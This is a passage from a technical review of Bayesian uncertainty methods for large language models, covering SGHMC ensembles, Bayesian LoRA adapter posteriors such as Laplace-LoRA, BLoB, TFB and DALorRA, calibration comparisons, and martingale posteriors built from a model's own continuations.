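Duffield and colleagues also tested parallel SGHMC on Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3. They froze everything except the last attention layer, which has 218 million parameters, and trained ten versions of that layer on science textbooks, using different random noise for each version. The ten versions have about 2.2 billion parameters in total, compared with 80 billion for ten copies of the whole model. Training took about 16 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

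For the test, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 factual statements about science, which they then checked. They removed the last word of each statement and measured the model's uncertainty about what came next, then repeated the test with the statements translated into Samoan, a language the textbooks did not cover. A good uncertainty score should be higher for Samoan than for English, and AUROC measures how often it is. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same layer once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary training method.

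| | Llama 3 without fine-tuning | SGD | One SGHMC chain | Ten SGHMC chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, total uncertainty | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, mutual information | – | – | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| Loss on English | 4.68 | 4.20 | 4.28 | 4.40 |
| Loss on Samoan | 11.41 | 9.87 | 9.98 | 9.83 |

Detection AUROC rose from 0.80 with SGD to 0.95 with the mutual information of the ten chains. Averaging raised the AUROC for total uncertainty to 0.90, two thirds of the gain, and separating out the epistemic part added the other 0.05. This fits the earlier point that total uncertainty can be high even when the models agree.

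However, the ten-chain ensemble had a slightly higher loss on English than SGD, 4.40 against 4.20. The difference could be partly luck, because the SGD loss varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of 0.14 and there was only one ensemble. Both did poorly on the task, typically giving the correct token a probability of about 1.2% for the ensemble and 1.5% for SGD.

The single chain shows that mutual information alone can be unreliable. Its AUROC was 0.17, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the Samoan statements usually got lower scores than the English ones. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed near one solution, so its samples were almost identical and agreed even on text they predicted very badly. By contrast, Izmailov and colleagues found that one long chain captured nearly the same range of predictions as several on small classifiers. Their sampler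 used the full dataset and far more computation, so a language model trained with a normal amount of computation may not get the same benefit.

The experiment did not include an ordinary deep ensemble of the same layer, so it is unclear how much the added noise contributed beyond training ten versions. Telling Samoan from English is also easy enough for a simple language detector. We can't tell from the result whether the ten chains would disagree about a false but fluent English sentence, which is the harder and more common problem.

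### Whether sampling is now affordable

Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling has lost its main disadvantage, which was that it took 10 or 100 times as long as ordinary training. In recent comparisons, sampling takes about as long as the training that finds a good starting point for each chain. On a small engineering dataset, a deep ensemble needed 35 networks to match the predictions of one chain. For an image model with 22 million parameters, the sampler and the deep ensemble were equally accurate, but the sampler gave the correct answer a higher average log probability (−0.77 against −0.99).

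Liang and colleagues report a less favourable figure, finding that sampling the true posterior takes more than ten times as long as training one network, even with unlimited parallel chains, because each chain needs time to settle. When they stopped after about the time needed for ordinary training, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo classified only 78% of the digits correctly, against 92% for the single network. Centring the prior on the trained network's weights raised accuracy to 93%, but the samples no longer came from the original posterior.

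The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sommer and Rügamer start their chains from trained networks and concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks. They claim that the samples are useful even without that guarantee, which is a weaker claim than saying that they come from the posterior. They also cite the Llama 3 experiment as evidence that sampling scales to language models, although that experiment compared sampling with a single SGD model.

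Predicting with the samples still takes a lot of compute because every stored set of weights needs its own forward pass. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction can take up to 1,000 times as much compute as with one network, and they propose compressing many samples into a few informative ones. They also concede that the benefit of epistemic uncertainty for open-ended text generation is still unclear, and expect more benefit in tasks where a language model chooses from fixed answers, such as triage.

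Obtaining several models is hardest in pretraining, because each model repeats the stage that uses the most compute. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied ensembles of their own character-level language models, which predict text one character at a time, along with many open-weight models. Disagreement fell slowly with size, by roughly 17% to 37% for every tenfold increase in parameters. For large models, it takes less compute to share one pretrained network and vary a small part of it. That part can be much smaller than the 218 million weights in the Llama 3 experiment. In another experiment, on Llama 2, Duffield and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters with only about 200,000 parameters. These adapters are small trainable corrections to frozen weight matrices.

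## Placing the posterior on a small fine-tuned adapter

Most Bayesian work on large language models concerns fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further for one task. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this focus. First, pretrained models are already fairly well calibrated because they learn from so much text, but a fine-tuning set may hold only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and models trained on so little tend to be overconfident. Second, fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, which leaves room for the extra computation a posterior requires.

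The overconfidence can be severe. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on Winogrande-small, a set of 640 training questions that each offer two ways to fill a gap in a sentence. The model chose correctly on 67% of test questions, but its log loss was 3.15. Giving both options 50% every time would have produced a loss of 0.69. A loss as high as 3.15 implies that the model typically gave the correct option a probability of around 1 in 10,000 when it chose wrongly.

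### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone. For a weight matrix W₀ with input x, it adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

output = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4096, so together they have 2 × 8 × 4096 = 65,536 weights, which is 256 times fewer. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

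Researchers usually attach adapters to some of the matrices in every attention layer and to the output layer. For Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (2024), this gives about 4.5 million trainable weights, or 0.06% of the model. A posterior over the adapter covers only these weights and treats the other 8 billion as known.

### A Gaussian around the trained adapter

Laplace-LoRA, the method of Yang and colleagues, leaves training unchanged and estimates the posterior afterwards. Ordinary fine-tuning with weight decay finds the adapter weights θ* that maximise the log posterior, up to a constant:

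L(θ) = log p(data | θ) + log p(θ)

The prior p(θ) is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so a second-order expansion has no linear term:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The matrix H measures how sharply the log posterior curves downwards in each direction. Exponentiating both sides gives a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance H⁻¹. For example, if moving a single weight by 0.1 lowers the log posterior by 2, then H is 400 and the weight's standard deviation is 1/√400, or 0.05.

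The curvature H = F + λI is the sum of a data term F and a prior term λI. In directions the data do not constrain, F is close to zero, so the weights keep the prior's variance. The epistemic uncertainty comes from these directions.

Even for 4.5 million weights, F is too large to compute in full. Yang and colleagues use the Fisher information, which estimates curvature from products of gradients and can never be negative. They ignore interactions between layers and simplify each layer's block. For a layer with input a, let g be the gradient of the log probability with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the weight matrix is then the product g aᵀ, and the layer's block of F is a sum over N examples of Kronecker products (every entry of one matrix times every entry of the other). The Kronecker-factored approximation averages the two parts separately:

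F_layer ≈ N × average(a aᵀ) ⊗ average(g gᵀ)

For one matrix A with 32,768 weights, the full block would have more than a billion entries, while the two factors have 4096 × 4096 and 8 × 8 entries. The larger factor is as big as the original weight matrix, so Yang and colleagues store a low-rank version of it. They also tried treating all weights as independent, which takes even less memory, but this improved calibration inconsistently.

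To make predictions, they replace the network f with a straight-line approximation around θ*, where J contains the gradients of the logits (the scores that the network converts into probabilities):

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(θ − θ*)

A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so the logits are Gaussian with mean f(x, θ*) and covariance J H⁻¹ Jᵀ. To make a prediction, one draws many sets of logits from this distribution, converts each to probabilities and averages the results. Earlier work had commonly found that this linearized method predicts better than drawing weights and running the full network with them.

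Averaging over the posterior makes the model less confident. Suppose one of two options leads by 3 logits, which gives it a probability of 95%. If the lead has a standard deviation of 3 logits, the average probability is about 81%. With two options, the same option stays ahead because the noise is symmetric, which helps explain why Laplace-LoRA hardly affects accuracy.

Yang and colleagues set the prior's λ to the value that makes the training data most probable under the Gaussian approximation, so they don't need to hold out any examples.

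On Winogrande-small, Laplace-LoRA lowered the log loss from 3.15 to 0.60 and the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 31.2% to 2.1%. Accuracy barely changed, going from 67.4% to 67.3%. Applying the method only to the output layer's adapter lowered the calibration error only to 22.8%. Applying it to all the adapters used 1% to 5% more memory than ordinary LoRA training.

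Temperature scaling achieves much of this gain without a posterior. It divides all logits by a single number chosen on held-out examples. When Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data, temperature scaling lowered the Winogrande-small log loss from 2.75 to 0.68, and Laplace-LoRA lowered it to 0.66. But Laplace-LoRA had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling on five of six datasets, with 7.8% against 12.8% on Winogrande-small.

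In principle, a posterior should have a larger advantage over temperature scaling on unfamiliar questions, because the spread of its logits depends on the input, while a single temperature does not. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both methods on models fine-tuned on elementary science questions and tested on computer science, engineering, law and health. Laplace-LoRA is more complicated than temperature scaling but had only a slightly lower calibration error, averaging 17.2% over the four subjects compared with 18.2%.

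### Learning the spread during training

A posterior fitted after training depends on whatever weights the training happened to reach. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, therefore learn the weights and their spread together. BLoB stands for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation, and it is a form of variational inference. Every entry of A has a Gaussian distribution with its own mean M and standard deviation Ω, while B has fixed values once training ends. Each training step draws a new A and adjusts M, Ω and B to lower

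−E[log p(data | A, B)] + KL(q(A) ‖ p(A))

Here q(A) is the learned distribution and E is an average over draws from it. The prior p(A) is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so the second term has a simple form:

KL = Σ [(M² + Ω²) / 2σ² − ln Ω] + constant

The first part of the objective rises when noise in A makes the predictions worse, so it narrows the distribution of any weight that the fit depends on. The −ln Ω term grows without limit as Ω approaches zero, which stops the distributions from collapsing to a point estimate. A weight with little effect on the fit ends up with a spread close to the prior's.

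B has no distribution because it starts at zero. Random values in both matrices would make the adapter's output fluctuate a lot early in training. Leaving B out of the posterior also halves the additional memory.

Wang and colleagues change the relative weight of the two parts during training, so the Gaussian they obtain may not be the one closest to the posterior. Part of its spread comes from this tuning choice, as with a cooled posterior.

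With Llama 2 on Winogrande-small, ordinary LoRA had a calibration error of 29.8%. BLoB reduced it to 9.4% when it averaged predictions from ten draws of A, and to 20.6% when it made a single prediction using only the means. Training with noise therefore accounts for almost half of the improvement, even without sampling the posterior afterwards. The single prediction was slightly more accurate than the average of ten, at 70.9% against 69.1%.

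### Adding noise to a finished adapter

Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) needs neither retraining nor gradients. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) add random noise to a trained adapter. They measure the log loss on 500 examples, then search in five steps for the largest noise level that changes the loss by no more than 0.3%. The examples don't need labels, because the adapter's own answers can be used instead.

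The noise should have the same effect regardless of how the correction is split between A and B. Shi and colleagues rewrite B as its singular value decomposition, U diag(d) Vᵀ, and move Vᵀ into A. They then add noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ to row i of the new A. Multiplying by U diag(d) scales that row's noise by dᵢ, so the noise in the full weight matrix has standard deviation σ in every direction the adapter can change.

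Shi and colleagues prove that their search solves a variational problem similar to BLoB's. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards near zero noise and that the prior is a wider Gaussian centred on the trained weights. Under these assumptions, any relative weight on the KL term has a corresponding loss tolerance that gives the same noise level.

Only one weight on the KL term gives standard variational inference, and the theorem does not give the matching tolerance. It therefore does not show that a tolerance of 0.3% corresponds to the posterior, and the user's choice of tolerance sets the amount of uncertainty. When Shi and colleagues replaced the limit on the loss with a 1% limit on the share of answers that could change, the calibration error for the same adapter on Winogrande-small fell from 8.2% to 3.0%. Noise of equal size in all directions also does not reflect which directions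 the training data constrained, information that Laplace-LoRA takes from the curvature.

### Several adapters, or one with switches

A LoRA ensemble is a deep ensemble of adapters that share one frozen model, so storing its members takes little space.

Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both use ensembles of three as a baseline, but they average the logits rather than the probabilities. This can make a large difference. If one adapter favours an answer by 6 logits and another is against it by 2, the average lead is 2 logits, which gives the answer a probability of 88%. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 56%, which is the posterior predictive probability when the two predictors have equal weight. Their results may therefore understate how much an ensemble can improve calibration.

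The adapter can also supply many models by switching parts of itself on and off. At rank 8, the product BA is a sum of eight components, each made from one column of B and one row of A. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, give every component a switch z that is either 0 or 1:

correction = z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + … + z₈b₈a₈

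Their method, DALorRA, learns the probability π that each switch is on, along with single values for A and B. The objective again combines the expected log loss with a KL term, which is now

Σ [π ln(π/p₀) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − p₀))]

where p₀ is the prior probability that a switch is on. An on/off switch has no gradient, so training uses a smooth substitute that takes values between 0 and 1. For prediction, DALorRA draws ten sets of switches and averages the probabilities. On Llama 3.1 it adds only 520 trainable numbers, eight for each of 65 adapted matrices, whereas BLoB adds about 2.1 million.

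DALorRA resembles Monte Carlo dropout applied to whole components, but it learns the switching probabilities from the data. This partly addresses the objection that a fixed dropout rate cannot represent a posterior. Zhang and colleagues also got better results by learning the probabilities than by switching off a fixed number of components at random, even with the best number, which varied between tasks.

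Contextual LoRA (C-LoRA), by Rahmati and colleagues, uses small modules to adjust the uncertainty to each input. It adds about 578,000 parameters, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests it took roughly three to four times as long to train as ordinary LoRA.

### The methods compared on Llama 3.1

Zhang and colleagues compare all these methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The chemistry and physics columns show results for adapters fine-tuned on elementary science questions and tested on college-level ones. All values except log loss are percentages.

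| Method | Winogrande-small: accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Chemistry: accuracy | Calibration error | Physics: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 77.9 | 17.0 | 0.88 | 45.8 | 32.5 | 42.4 | 38.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 78.0 | 16.1 | 0.83 | 47.9 | 30.9 | 46.5 | 33.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 78.8 | 14.7 | 0.75 | 49.7 | 18.9 | 44.4 | 26.8 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.1 | 4.2 | 0.56 | 48.3 | 14.5 | 46.2 | 13.2 |
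| BLoB | 77.3 | 8.8 | 0.58 | 43.8 | 14.8 | 47.0 | 12.3 |
| TFB | 74.7 | 8.2 | 0.59 | 42.7 | 15.3 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| C-LoRA | 77.3 | 16.8 | 0.99 | 45.6 | 26.5 | 40.4 | 30.3 |
| DALorRA | 77.4 | 7.8 | 0.58 | 50.0 | 14.6 | 47.2 | 15.5 |

The first four rows match Shi and colleagues' previously published results to the last decimal place. They probably come from the same runs, so they do not count as an independent replication.

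On Winogrande-small, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, TFB and DALorRA cut the calibration error of the point estimate by about half or more. The ensemble reduces it only slightly. Most methods differ little in accuracy relative to the sampling error, which is about 1.2 percentage points for a test of 1,267 questions.

The chemistry and physics tests have only about 100 questions each, so each accuracy has a sampling error of about 5 points, which is too large to rank the methods by accuracy. The calibration errors are also imprecise, because sorting 100 questions into 15 confidence bins leaves so few in each that even a perfectly calibrated model would have a calibration error of roughly 10% by chance. The point estimate is clearly overconfident, with calibration errors of 32.5% and 38.4%. The four best methods have errors between 12.3% and 16.3%, and differences this small are weak evidence that one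 is better calibrated than another.

Assigning equal probability to all four options gives a log loss of 1.39. The point estimate did worse than this, with 1.91 on chemistry and 2.25 on physics. DALorRA had 1.25 on both subjects, and Laplace-LoRA had 1.27 on chemistry and 1.28 on physics. These two methods removed most of the harm from overconfidence, but their probabilities were only slightly more informative than a uniform guess.

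Sampling may not be the reason for the improvement on unfamiliar subjects. Zhang and colleagues also tested SoRA, which learns how strongly to use each rank component but makes a single deterministic prediction. Its calibration error was 13.9% on chemistry and 16.2% on physics, about as good as the Bayesian methods. On Winogrande-small, its error was 15.9%, and the Bayesian methods were better calibrated.

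The extra computation comes mainly at prediction time. On one Nvidia A40 GPU, ordinary LoRA took 104 seconds to answer the Winogrande-small test questions. With ten samples each, BLoB took 1,058 seconds, DALorRA 810 and C-LoRA 715. BLoB took about ten times as long as ordinary LoRA, as expected from ten full passes.

Restricting the noise to the output layer avoids most of this extra computation, because the earlier layers need to run only once. Shi and colleagues tried this with TFB on a combined test from six datasets. The point estimate took 118 seconds and had a calibration error of 4.7%. Sampling the whole adapter ten times took 1,114 seconds and reduced the error to 1.1%. Sampling only the last layer ten times took 182 seconds and gave the same error. The same restriction worked far less well for Laplace-LoRA on Winogrande-small, so its success may depend on the method or on having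 more training data.

### Laplace results that do not fit together

Laplace-LoRA has the lowest calibration error on Winogrande-small, and its other figures there are consistent with that. A model that is right 76% of the time and always 76% confident would have a log loss of 0.55, close to the reported 0.56. The figures for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, are harder to believe.

| Who ran Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Easy | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
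|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 85.1% | 5.4% | 0.49 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 33.3% | 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 85.3% | 45.9% | 0.97 |
| Shi and colleagues, and again Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.7% | 5.3% | 1.04 |

In the last row, an accuracy of 90.7% and a calibration error of 5.3% imply an average confidence of at least 85%. If the model always gave its chosen answer a probability of 85% and split the rest evenly among three others, its log loss would be about 0.42. The reported loss of 1.04 means the correct answer typically received a probability of only 35%. The Laplace step more than doubled the adapter's loss, from 0.46 to 1.04.

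A loss near 1 fits the second and third rows much better. In those rows the model was usually right but far too unsure, which raises both the loss and the calibration error. The calibration error of 5.3% is most likely a mistake or from a different run. OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, two more sets of science questions, show the same mismatch on Llama 3.1.

This also makes Laplace-LoRA's good results on chemistry and physics less convincing. A model that is underconfident in general will look well calibrated on questions it gets wrong half the time.

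Laplace-LoRA may still work well when tuned carefully. Wang and colleagues report that it failed on ARC-Challenge with the settings they used for every other dataset, and that they used special settings there. All the poor results come from groups proposing a competing method, while the good Llama 2 result comes from the group that invented Laplace-LoRA. An independent comparison with equal tuning would be more useful than another row in the table.

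### What multiple-choice tests leave out

In all these comparisons, the model answers with one token from a short list, such as A, B, C or D, so the tests do not show whether a posterior over adapters helps with a whole written answer, where errors build up and many wordings can be correct. When answers are longer, each sampled adapter must write its own complete answer, for the same reason that a dropout selection must stay fixed for a whole sequence.

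Calibration error and log loss also score only the averaged probabilities, so they do not test whether disagreement between the samples identifies missing knowledge. Temperature scaling does well on both measures even though it uses a single predictor, for which the mutual information is zero. Checking whether the samples separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires a different test, such as whether their disagreement falls after the model is trained on additional relevant data.

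Two recent experiments go beyond multiple choice. In one, Zhang and colleagues used sampled adapters to generate free-form answers to general knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and took the share of matching answers as the confidence. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.82 for both DALorRA and BLoB and 0.81 for TFB. But the comparison doesn't include an ordinary LoRA model answering each question several times. Random sampling from one model also produces disagreement, so we don't know how much the posterior contributes.

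Lin and colleagues tested larger models on competition mathematics. Their method, Bayesian-LoRA, makes both A and B random and controls each through a small matrix with a learned distribution. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba, it lowered the log loss on the chain of thought (the written reasoning) from 2.17 to 0.51, compared with 0.81 for Laplace-LoRA and 1.21 for BLoB. Calibration error fell from 12.2% to 5.8%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model improved less, from 1.10 to 0.72 in log loss and from 9.0% to 6.3% in calibration error. These results are good evidence that adapter posteriors can improve token probabilities on larger models and longer text. But for the final answers, Lin and colleagues report only accuracy, which rose from 49.8% to 51.1% on the smaller model and hardly changed on the larger one, so the results don't show whether the models were less confident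 in their wrong solutions.

Freezing the pretrained weights limits this approach even in larger models. If the base model never learned a fact, every sampled adapter starts without it, and a few thousand fine-tuning examples on another subject will not supply it. Comparing the adapters may not reveal this shared uncertainty, just as with networks that have learned the same mixture. Finding it requires a method that examines what the base model has learned.

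## Recovering a posterior from a model's own continuations

Comparing adapters leaves out any uncertainty that the frozen base model already contains. Another method estimates that uncertainty from a single set of weights, by sampling long continuations of the data instead of sampling models. It treats epistemic uncertainty as missing data. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news site that has just published an article. The site does not know how popular the article will be, but it would know if it could see every reader's response. A model that predicts one response at a time can fill in the missing responses many times. If the article's popularity is similar across the completed records, little epistemic uncertainty remains.

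### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability does not depend on the order of its elements. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are not independent, but they are exchangeable, because heads, heads, tails is as probable as tails, heads, heads. Words in a sentence are not exchangeable, so *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies the idea to larger units, such as whole documents or question-answer pairs.

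In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that the probabilities of any infinite exchangeable sequence have the form

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ P(y₁ | θ) × … × P(yₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

The sequence behaves as if someone drew a hidden parameter θ once from the distribution π and then drew every element independently given θ. This is the Bayes mixture again, with π as the prior and one predictor for each value of θ. An exchangeable sequence model therefore predicts exactly like a Bayesian learner, even if nobody wrote down a prior. The hidden parameter is also a function of the infinite sequence. For a coin, it is the long-run share of heads, so uncertainty about θ is uncertainty about the tosses still to come.

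De Finetti's theorem requires a sequence that can be extended forever and stay exchangeable. Two draws without replacement from a bag with one red and one black ball are exchangeable, but they always give one ball of each colour. Any mixture of independent, identically distributed draws would sometimes give two reds or two blacks.

These results suggest an explanation of in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If the model treats the examples as exchangeable, it is in effect updating a posterior over θ. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that language models do this implicitly, by inferring which hidden concept produced the examples. The argument that training pulls a network towards the mixture over its sources also supports this explanation.

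### Simulating the missing data

Ye and Namkoong set out the procedure as follows.

1. Put the observed data in the model's context.
2. Sample the next element, add it to the context, and continue until the sequence is much longer than the observed data.
3. Compute the quantity of interest from the completed sequence, such as the share of heads.
4. Return to the observed data, repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and measure the spread of the results.

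Cai and colleagues show that if the model's probabilities are correct, each run gives an exact draw from the posterior of the chosen quantity. The quantity does not have to be an average. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes the general version, in which one fits a model to each completed dataset and each set of fitted parameters is one draw.

The Beta distribution gives a case that one can check by hand. Suppose that Beta(a, b) describes the uncertainty about a coin's chance of landing heads. The next toss is then heads with probability a/(a + b), each observed head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every bias as equally likely, seven heads and three tails lead to Beta(8, 4). After 799 heads and 399 tails, the result is Beta(800, 400). Both give the next toss a 0.667 probability of heads. The standard deviation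 of the bias is

√[ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1))]

which is 0.131 for Beta(8, 4) and 0.014 for Beta(800, 400).

Simulation shows the difference because the model conditions on its own samples. Under Beta(8, 4), a sampled head raises the probability of heads on the next toss to 9/13, or 0.692, and a tail lowers it to 8/13, or 0.615. Early tosses therefore influence later ones, and different runs settle at different frequencies. Under Beta(800, 400), a sampled toss changes the probability by less than 0.001, so every run stays close to 0.667. The table gives the standard deviation, across runs, of the share of heads in the simulated tosses.

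| Simulated tosses per run | Beta(8, 4) | Beta(800, 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.471 | 0.471 |
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.150 |
| 100 | 0.138 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.132 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.131 | 0.014 |

With one toss the two cases look identical. Short runs still contain a lot of ordinary coin-tossing noise. The more data the model has already seen, the longer the runs must be to distinguish the epistemic part from that noise. Recording the model's final predicted probability in each run, instead of the share of heads, avoids the noise but underestimates the epistemic spread. After 1,000 tosses, the estimated spread for Beta(800, 400) is 0.009, because the predictions have not yet moved as far apart as they eventually will.

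The entropy decomposition also applies to these results, with each run's long-run frequency treated as one predictor. Total uncertainty about the next toss is 0.637 nats in both cases, but the mutual information is 0.040 nats for Beta(8, 4) and 0.0004 nats for Beta(800, 400).

### The martingale property

Nothing in an ordinary transformer guarantees exchangeability, since it reads its context in order. A weaker condition is enough for the simulated runs to have a well-defined limit. When the model extends the data with its own samples, its prediction should stay the same on average:

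E[P(next = y | data and sampled continuation)] = P(next = y | data)

A process is a martingale if its expected future value equals its present value. The Beta(8, 4) predictor satisfies this condition, since 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3. Any one run can move the prediction, but the samples should not move it in a predictable direction, because they contain no information from outside the model. Falck and colleagues call a violation of the martingale condition an "introspective hallucination".

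If the condition holds, a theorem by Joseph Doob guarantees that the prediction in each run converges. The distribution of these limits over many runs is the martingale posterior, which Fong, Holmes and Walker introduced in 2023. For a Bayesian model with exchangeable data, this is the same distribution over predictors that the ordinary posterior gives.

Making a model ignore the order of its context does not guarantee the martingale property. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which each outcome is 0 or 1. The model assigns probability 1/3 to a 0 for each of the first two outcomes, regardless of what the first was. For the third outcome, the probability of a 0 is the average of the first two outcomes, so their order makes no difference. Yet if the first outcome is 1, the probability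 of a 0 is 1/3 for the second outcome and, on average, 5/6 for the third.

### Do language models satisfy it?

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They motivated the test with the example of a drug trial of 100 patients. After 50 results, the company running the trial could have a language model simulate the other 50 many times and use the simulations to decide whether to stop early. If the model's predictions drift as it adds simulated patients, the decision will depend partly on the drift.

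The tests used three kinds of data: zeros and ones with a fixed chance of a one (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), numbers from a bell curve with mean −1, 0 or 1, and short texts recording whether each patient had a symptom and a disease. One statistic checked whether the average outcome drifted along the continuation. Another multiplied each outcome by the difference between two later outcomes, which should average zero. Falck and colleagues compared both statistics with the range an exact Bayesian model produces under the same sampling procedure.

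When models saw 50 zeros and ones and generated 25 more, most stayed within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. On the bell-curve data, with 100 observations and continuations of 50, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property, but GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patient texts. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the extra training that makes models follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on the zeros and ones.

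Long continuations are harder partly because errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. This is a problem for the method because separating the two kinds of uncertainty in the coin example requires long runs.

For a third statistic, Falck and colleagues estimated the chance of a one from each run and measured how the interquartile range of these estimates, the width of their middle half, shrank as the prompt contained more data. The range should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n observations. The largest GPT-3 and Mistral came close to this rate, but the range shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had little data.

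These models date from 2020 to 2023, and later tests have had more mixed results. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each model's earlier answers kept in its context. In their illustration with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the prompt already contained five independently sampled answers, and smaller still after fine-tuning that pushed the early predictions towards the later ones.

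Less drift did not always mean better calibration. On everyday reasoning questions, adding the five answers raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 78%, the same as asking the question once, but raised its calibration error from 12.7% to 19.7%. Adding fine-tuning as well lowered the error to 6.7%. Repeated answers to one question are also hard to interpret because they are not new observations. A model that copies its first answer would settle on different answers in different runs, and this spread would look like missing knowledge even if the question had several equally good answers.

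Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that exact consistency is too strict a standard, because sensitivity to order matters for prediction only as far as it raises the log loss. They gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 zeros and ones and mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions. The expected loss was higher than that of the exact Bayesian answer by only 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one.

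This is a fair defence of the models as predictors, but recovering a posterior requires more accuracy. The average error in the predicted probability was about 0.04 for the smaller model and 0.03 for the larger. After 256 observations, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of at most 0.031. An error that hardly affects the next prediction can therefore be as large as the posterior's standard deviation.

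Current models can also calculate a posterior explicitly. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that language models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated without reasoning. Models that reasoned first computed the posterior exactly when the problem specified the prior and the probabilities, and they stayed consistent over more than ten observations. With code execution, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula. Calculating the posterior explicitly is better when someone can write down the hypotheses, while simulated continuations are for cases where the prior exists only in what the model has learned.

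### Sequence models trained for the purpose

Ye and Namkoong trained small transformers on sequences of inputs and noisy outputs, each generated from its own hidden regression coefficients. They let the model continue each sequence, fitted a regression to every completed dataset, and compared the fitted coefficients with draws from the exact posterior, which is known for this problem.

Their best design left out positional information and used a modified attention pattern. With 0.2 million parameters, it came far closer to the exact posterior than a GPT-2 design with 9 million. Training on longer sequences greatly reduced the divergence from the exact posterior. With one hidden coefficient, the divergence was 10.7 after training on sequences of 2 observations, 0.083 with 8 and 0.025 with 32. With eight coefficients, it was 6.2 with 8 observations and 0.19 with 128.

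Mittal and colleagues tested whether long continuations improve decisions. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards, and its regret is the reward it loses by not always choosing the best one. Thompson sampling draws an average reward for each option from the posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. The agent therefore tries options that might be good and gradually stops choosing bad ones as evidence accumulates.

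A sequence model can supply these draws by averaging the rewards in a long simulated continuation. Some earlier methods sampled only the next reward, which mixes epistemic uncertainty with noise. Suppose one option gives an average reward of 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the other always gives 0. Even after unlimited data, a sampled next reward from the first option is negative 16% of the time, so the agent still chooses the worse option in 16% of rounds. Mittal and colleagues prove that in some bandit problems the one-step method's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With correct posterior draws, Thompson sampling's regret grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

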